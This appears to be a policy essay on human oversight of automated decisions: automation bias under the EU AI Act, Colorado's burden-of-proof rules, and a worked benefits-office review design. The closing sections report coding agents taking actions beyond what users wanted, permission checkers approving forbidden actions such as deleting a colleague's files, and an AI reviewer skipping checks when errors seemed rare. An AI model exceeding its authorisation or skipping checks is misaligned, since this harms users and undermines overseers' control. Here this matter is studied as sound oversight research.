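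Providers may also try to make reviewers aware of automation bias just by adding a notice to the manual. The evidence on whether general warnings work is mixed, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rated a discriminatory model as fair even after a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must show their measures work, since Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This reading is reasonable, but a provider could reply that the article requires only that reviewers be able to stay aware of the bias.

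Enforcement would be difficult on either reading. One bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. Re-enacting the decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training materials or check time stamps for implausibly fast approvals. Time stamps would expose a doctor who signs a refusal every second, but not a radiologist who studies an image carefully and then follows a wrong suggestion.

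The experts might also disagree about whether the output was wrong. Suppose a provider's fairness rule requires women to be selected at no less than 80% of the rate for men. If an employer selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the rule. But a reviewer could still consider the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's rule.

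The Act doesn't mention the opposite bias, which is rejecting a system's correct outputs. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage overrides. That could lead to worse decisions if the system is usually right.

Some systems may escape Article 14 because providers can decide that certain tools are not high-risk. One possible ground is that a tool isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that even a tool intended only to support a decision can sway the person making it.

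They propose that the technical standards now being written for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for the bias might be the best check, though they expect little willingness to accept the cost. A standard could at least include a checklist of known causes and remedies. Such a checklist seems more useful than a duty of awareness, because an inspector can check whether reviewers have time and evidence but can't observe what they are aware of.

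### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, puts the burden of proof on the organisation that uses the automated system. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, credit and insurance. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

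In August 2026 the attorney general's office proposed two ways to apply this test, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). In both, the state would presume influence if an output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, met two conditions:

1. The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the information she received.
2. It was consistent with the outcome.

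The two versions differed in how an organisation could rebut the presumption. Under the first, it could show that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before the output was available, had never seen the output, had decided against it, or had applied a documented cut-off, such as a minimum grade average. Under the second, it could show that she had the authority and knowledge to decide for herself and had independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome.

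The attorney general adopted the final wording on 19 November. Judging by the passages quoted by Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, it is closer to the second version. An employer can offer evidence that the person deciding:

- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to carry out her own review
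- had expertise in the subject
- made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. Because she saw the scores, the state still presumes that they mattered, but the employer can probably rebut this with evidence of her review. An employer can't rebut the presumption if its manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

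The presumption decides whether the law covers the use of the tool, not whether anyone discriminated. If it stands, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, and AI "may not assist" in it. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) limited the right to human review to what is "commercially reasonable". It also required the explanation to describe the human reviewer's role, for example by stating that the tool's score counted as much as the interviewers' scores.

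California's regulations take effect on the same day but apply only if a business uses an output to make a significant decision "without human involvement" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If a manager did all this, California's rules would not apply to the decision, but in Colorado her employer would still have to rebut the presumption.

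Colorado's list should catch the worst arrangements. The Polish job centre clerks had no time to consider the computer's profiles, and Cigna's doctors didn't open patients' files, so neither organisation could have produced the evidence listed. But the list mostly describes the conditions for a good review, and the system can still sway a reviewer who has them. The analysts whose coding agent took a side had plenty of other information and still usually agreed with it. A judgement that the reviewer recorded before seeing the score would be much better evidence of independent review, whether or not answering first improves decisions.

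The rules may go untested in practice for some time. Staney reports that they were adopted but not yet final in early December, and that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on the AI company xAI's challenge to the law. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption should be narrower and that businesses need at least another year. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise isn't binding.

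### What the rules take for granted

The EDPS paper on human oversight, which is guidance and not a legal interpretation, lists assumptions that can make such rules fail. One is that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. The paper recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating on its own when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. Colorado's presumption is similar, but seeing a score can be enough for it to apply, whereas the EDPS recommendation depends on how much reviewers rely on the system.

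The paper's example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor calls this a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement doesn't prove bias, since the officers may have agreed with the tool on the merits.

Another assumption is that reviewers are free to disagree. They may hold back because they would be blamed if they overruled the machine and it turned out to be right. People with relevant expertise may also have no power over the system. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group couldn't change how the regulator used the algorithm.

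Rules may also rely on machines passing difficult cases to a person. A benefits system can do this only if somebody has programmed it to recognise them, for example when a claimant's payslips contradict their declared income. Otherwise, the reviewer may never see the cases where she would be most useful.

### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that most of them depend on reviewers reliably recognizing when an algorithm is wrong, which people can't do. Requiring reviewers' involvement to be "meaningful" doesn't give them that ability.

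Green also argues that these policies can make things worse. An agency that might otherwise have to defend a flawed algorithm can point to the official who makes the final decision. The policy gives the public a false sense of security, and the official takes the blame for failures that began with whoever built or bought the system.

He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval. For example, before using a fraud model, the DWP would have to show that officials catch wrong referrals.

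The experiments strongly support the first argument, but it is too broad if it means reviewers are never useful. Allegheny County's call screeners had information that the faulty scores lacked, and they overrode many of those scores. Green's requirement for evidence would allow for such cases.

The second argument is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have dropped if they couldn't promise human oversight. Some agencies run systems without that promise, as Australia did with Robodebt, which ran for years with no human check on the debts.

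### Reasons to keep a person anyway

A reviewer who rarely catches errors may still be worth having. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people in automated systems can have roles besides correcting mistakes, such as slowing a process down, treating the person affected with respect or taking responsibility for the result. Measuring only the share of errors caught would miss these benefits.

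Authority to override the system matters because no rule can anticipate every case. A reviewer who approves 999 correct outputs is useful if she can notice and stop one absurd refusal. If she can't override it, the person affected may have to wait for a court to do so.

The right to contest a decision is probably the best reply to Green, because it depends less on the reviewer's vigilance. A claimant who appeals points to a particular mistake and often brings evidence that neither the machine nor the first official had. But the right is worth little to someone who doesn't know why they were refused. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made this point in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on Colorado's rules. It calls for reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered. Many people also never appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% would.

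Accountability is a weaker reason for having a person review every output. Someone should answer for a wrongful refusal, but blaming an official who had no time or evidence to judge the case makes her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over. Green would hold the agency responsible for choosing the system, which seems fairer and more likely to get the system changed.

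These replies are compatible with most of his proposal. If a test showed that officials caught almost none of a system's errors, the agency could no longer cite their review as a safeguard, but claimants would still need a way to appeal to someone with the power to overturn the decision.

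## A review process worked through step by step

In this invented example, a benefits office has to show, as Green proposes, that its officials catch the mistakes of the system they review. Each month the system issues 10,000 recommendations to pay or refuse a claim, and 4% are wrong. If the office followed every recommendation, it would make 400 wrong decisions and 9,600 correct ones.

### Saying what the review is for

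Without human review, the screener would make 400 wrong decisions, so the review has to leave fewer than that. The office sets a target of 300 and writes down what counts as wrong. To keep the sums simple, every wrong decision in this example costs £500, whether it is a wrongful refusal or a wrongful payment.

### Auditing the results by group

Before release, the office runs the screener on past claims whose correct answers it has established independently. It then compares how often the screener wrongly refuses eligible people in each group. If the true rates are 2% in one group and 5% in another, the comparison needs about 585 eligible claimants from each, by the formula used earlier for job applicants.

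Even if the system passes this audit, the invented office should repeat the audit on live claims and be prepared to stop using the system. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for an employee to investigate. It used 15 pieces of data, and the city analysed it for bias before the pilot, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. The Rainforest Journalism Fund, which supported an investigation of the project, reports that the city revised the model after tests showed bias. Some biases remained in the live pilot, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system.

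### Choosing which files people see

American states face the same choice with SNAP, the federal programme that helps poor households buy food. Arizona uses data to pick its highest-risk cases for an expert team, according to U.S. Digital Response's *What state leaders heard about reducing SNAP payment error rates*.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal audit data to simulate three ways of choosing cases to review. The first uses a risk model, which ranks cases by their chance of containing an error but doesn't locate the error. The second uses AI flags, which identify specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, but can't reveal a job the applicant never mentioned. The third combines the two. Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

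Twenty-seven jurisdictions began with error rates of 6% or more, the level at which states will have to pay part of the benefit bill. The combination brought 26 of them below 6%, compared with 25 for the risk model alone and 19 for the flags alone. Where both the combination and the risk model alone brought the rate below 6%, the risk model typically cost about seven times as much.

Much of that saving comes from the assumptions. One set is that a reviewer checks twelve flags an hour, 80% of the flags are real, and she corrects 80% of those, so she fixes about 7.7 errors an hour. Another is that an ordinary check takes ten minutes and finds half the errors, so if a quarter of the parts she checks contain an error, she fixes 0.75 an hour. The combination stayed cheaper in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions, but nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag SNAP errors as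 well as the assumptions require.

The invented office doesn't yet know where its screener goes wrong, so its officials read every file for the first three months.

### Evidence, time and authority

Each official spends 20 minutes on a file and reads 20 files a day, so the office needs 25 officials. They can read bank statements and phone an employer, which the screener can't do.

Colorado's rules look for reviewers with time, authority and expertise. According to Duke Health's *Comment* on medical AI, reviewers also need to be able to intervene in practice. Paperwork can get in the way. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid lump harmless when an AI tool flags it as suspicious. To override the tool, she has to document and justify her decision not to do a biopsy. The office can at least equalise the paperwork by having its officials name the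 document that supports their decision, whether they approve or override.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take. If the time falls while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may have stopped paying attention. But they warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start adjusting their pace to satisfy the measure. The office could reduce both problems by looking only at team totals.

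### Judging a random sample independently

Each month the office draws 500 files at random. Two other officials decide each one without seeing what the screener or the reviewer concluded, and a third settles any disagreement. State auditors do something similar for SNAP. They take a random sample of cases every month, interview the participants again and collect new evidence. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal to audit random samples of medical AI's work.

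If 20 of the 500 recommendations are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4% (95% interval about 2.3% to 5.7%). The sample gives a much less precise estimate of how well the reviewers catch errors. If they caught 12 of the 20, their catch rate could be anything from just under 40% to almost 80%.

### Seeding errors

To get a better estimate, the office adds 200 files with recommendations it knows are wrong. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes this as a test for any executive who relies on human oversight. The reviewers stop 120 of the 200, a catch rate of 60%. The 95% interval is

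0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200),

or about 53% to 67%. If they catch real errors equally often, they stop 240 of the 400 and let 160 through.

Making realistic test files takes work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a crime laboratory in Houston mixes test cases into its normal work, aiming for about 5% of cases. Analysts spotted 51 of the 901 test cases they completed between 2015 and 2018, sometimes because the evidence was too clean or the handwriting too neat, so staff began writing with their non-dominant hand. An analyst who spots a test gets a coffee-shop gift card, and one who guesses wrongly pays a dollar. The laboratory also warns the police officer named on a fake request, in case an analyst phones with a question.

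The benefits office would need a similar arrangement with employers. Otherwise it can seed only errors that are visible in the file, and the 60% figure won't cover errors that take a phone call to find.

The seeded errors should also resemble the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real ones they found from 68.7% to 74.4%. Detection rose by about eight percentage points for the letter that made up most of the planted targets, but by only three for the other letter, a rise that could be due to chance. An office that seeded only forged payslips might train its reviewers to find mainly those. It would do better to copy the mix of errors found in the independent sample.

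### Adjudicating the overrides

The reviewers also wrongly override 288 (3%) of the 9,600 correct recommendations. With the 160 errors they missed, that leaves 448 wrong decisions, more than the screener would have made alone. The review helps only if the false override rate is below 2.5% (240 / 9,600). One month's random sample would only narrow the rate to between about 1.5% and 4.5%, so the office couldn't tell whether its review was doing harm.

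The office sends all 528 overrides to another official for adjudication, which can change the result. This official sees both answers but isn't told which one came from the machine.

| | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|
| Screener alone | 400 |
| Review without adjudication | 448 |
| Adjudicator right on 55% of overrides | 398 |
| Adjudicator right on 70% | 318 |
| Adjudicator right on 85% | 239 |

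The review is worthwhile if the adjudicator does even slightly better than a coin flip. To meet the target of 300, she has to be right about 73% of the time, which may be difficult because people tend to disagree about the harder files.

The reviewers' rates may also be optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI agents that grade teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, the office would make 1,184 wrong decisions without adjudication. The best adjudicator in the table would reduce that to about 394, hardly fewer than the screener would make alone. The comparison is rough because the experts who objected often left their own ratings unchanged.

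### Keeping a log and setting a limit

The log records whether each override changed a refusal to a payment or a payment to a refusal, along with the claimant's group and the adjudicator's decision. If the log gave only a single override rate, reviewers who correct wrongful payments but never wrongful refusals could go unnoticed.

The office then sets the catch rate below which it suspends the screener. If the adjudicator is right 85% of the time and the false override rate is 3%, reviewers must catch at least 42% of errors for the office to meet its target of 300 wrong decisions. An estimate from 200 seeded errors is accurate to about seven percentage points, so the office adds that margin and suspends the screener if reviewers catch fewer than 98 of them (49%). If the true catch rate were 60%, chance alone would almost never lead to a suspension, and if it were only 42%, the office would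 fail to suspend the screener in about 3% of months.

The limit must change with the screener's error rate. If 6% of recommendations were wrong, reviewers would have to catch 67% of errors to meet the same target, and a team that catches 60% would now fall short.

One named person should have the power to suspend the system. When Gaube and colleagues tried their oversight framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that if two people were designated as overseers, neither would feel responsible. The office also needs a plan for claims that arrive during a suspension, such as paying urgent ones and checking them later.

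### Providing an appeal

Even with the best adjudicator, 239 wrong decisions remain. Cigna expected 5% of its patients to appeal. If half of the wrong decisions are refusals and claimants appeal at that rate, appeals will correct at most six. The refusal letter should give specific reasons. Successful appeals also show the office which errors its reviewers miss, and the office can then plant similar errors in other cases to test them.

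### Which steps have evidence behind them

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Stating a standard | Reasoning |
| Auditing by group | Reasoning, and Amsterdam's experience |
| Choosing which files people see | A randomised trial in breast screening, but only a simulation for benefits |
| Evidence the machine lacks | Experiments with radiologists, and child-welfare records |
| Time and authority | Mostly cases in which reviewers lacked them |
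| Independent random sample | Reasoning, and its use in SNAP |
| Seeded errors | Airport records for measuring reviewers, and laboratory experiments for improving them |
| Adjudication | Reasoning |
| Logging and suspension | Reasoning |
| Appeal | Reasoning, and cases in which appeals exposed errors |

No trial has tested the whole process together.

### Cost and delay

At £8 a file, reading everything costs £80,000 a month. The independent sample adds about £8,000 and adjudication £4,200. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme of planted cases needs at least two full-time staff, which adds another £8,000. The office therefore spends about £100,000 to prevent 161 wrong decisions worth £80,000, so on these figures the objection to the cost is correct.

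After three months, though, the office knows more about where the errors are. Suppose it can now flag 80% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones, and reviewers read only the 1,280 flagged files, with the same catch rate and false override rate as before.

| | Every file, with adjudication | Flagged files only |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed | 10,000 | 1,280 |
| Wrong decisions left | 239 | 237 |
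| Monthly cost | about £100,000 | about £25,000 |
| Value of errors prevented | about £80,000 | about £82,000 |

Reading fewer files works as well because reviewers see far fewer correct recommendations that they could wrongly override. Adjudication is no longer needed either. About 87% of the overrides are now right, so an adjudicator who is right 85% of the time would make the results slightly worse.

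The saving depends on how well the flags pick out errors. If they picked up only half, 309 wrong decisions would remain, and the office would miss its target. Nobody reads the other 8,720 files unless they fall into the random sample, so an office might still want a person to read every recommended refusal, for the claimant's sake. Seeding also slows down, and at 5% of the flagged files the office would need about three months to collect 200 results.

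Delay is a serious objection to reading every claim. About 500 claims arrive each working day, and 25 officials can read exactly 500. If three of them are ill for two weeks, 600 people will have to wait. Chohlas-Wood also warns that review before payment could lead to burdensome requests for documents, which the simulation doesn't measure. If officials read only flagged claims, most claimants don't have to wait for a review. For the rest, the office could limit the wait to two days, then pay the claim and finish the check afterwards.

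### Spotted tests and biased reviewers

Reviewers may learn to recognise the seeded files. If they recognise 30% of them and stop all of those, a measured catch rate of 60% means they caught only 43% of the rest. At that rate they would stop about 171 real errors, not 240. If they recognise 6%, roughly the share in Houston, the true rate is 57%. But the Houston figure includes only tests that analysts reported. In an earlier study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, airport screeners rated 34% of projected threats as visibly artificial or implausible. Rewarding reviewers for reporting suspected tests, as Houston does, at least lets the office measure the problem.

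Reviewers may also have their own biases, like the German bankers and recruiters who favoured Germans before they saw any model's advice. The office can test for this by giving the same seeded file to different reviewers under names that suggest different groups. With 100 files for each group, the office has a good chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least about 20 points, for example if reviewers catch 60% of errors that hurt one group and 40% of those that hurt the other. Detecting a ten-point gap would take almost four months of seeding. Adjudicators and the officials who judge the random sample should not see names unless the decision depends on the names.

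### Automating the routine checks

The office could also have another automated system do much of the checking. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for individual and team users of Claude Code. An automated check blocks risky commands, and the agent then looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user must approve commands by hand again. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

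The case for the change is strong when the danger is obvious. In the experiment where testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, the automated check stopped 937, or 89%. The testers stopped only six that the check would have let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

The check does worse on less obvious cases. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check had wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went further than the user wanted.

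An independent test found far more misses. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files and recorded which actions the agents' automated checkers approved.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 37% |
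| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 31% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 10% |

Most of the forbidden actions broke a rule that the checker hadn't been given. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say whose, and the checker approved deleting a colleague's. When the researchers added the missing rules, the checkers approved between 8% and 26% of the forbidden actions. Agents that had the rules from the start proposed no forbidden actions in 384 tasks. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

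The user presumably knew whose files she meant, so she had information the checker lacked. But she might not have read the command, and Yang and colleagues did not test people.

Automated checking therefore seems justified when the office can write down the rule, the file contains everything needed to apply it and a mistake can be undone. The automated check should also have done better than the officials on the same seeded errors, counting false overrides as well as misses. Comparing a payslip with the income on a claim form would probably qualify, but deciding whether to believe a claimant's explanation would not. People would still review recommended refusals, unusual claims and any change to the rules. Reviewing a rule change is the office's equivalent of approving an agent's plan.

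### Who checks the checker

The automated checker should be tested on the same seeded errors and random sample as the officials, by people who don't report to whoever built or operates it. In Houston, the staff who prepare the test cases are separate from the laboratory's sections and report directly to senior management.

A machine can also skip checks when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that could look up the figures in a financial draft. When the researchers told it that only 2% of drafts contained an error, it looked up nothing three times out of four. When it made nine lookups, it caught every planted error. Skipped checks are easier to fix in a machine than in a person, because the office can require every lookup on every file.

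Using several different checkers also helps. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the reviewers together caught 93. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also increase with each added checker. If three checkers each independently flag 3% of the office's correct recommendations, together they flag about 840 a month. A flag should therefore send the file to an official instead of stopping the payment.

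All seven errors that every AI reviewer missed were made by deleting information from the paper. Chohlas-Wood's simulated flags also miss omitted information. The officials' time is probably best spent finding what the file leaves out, by asking the claimant or phoning an employer.
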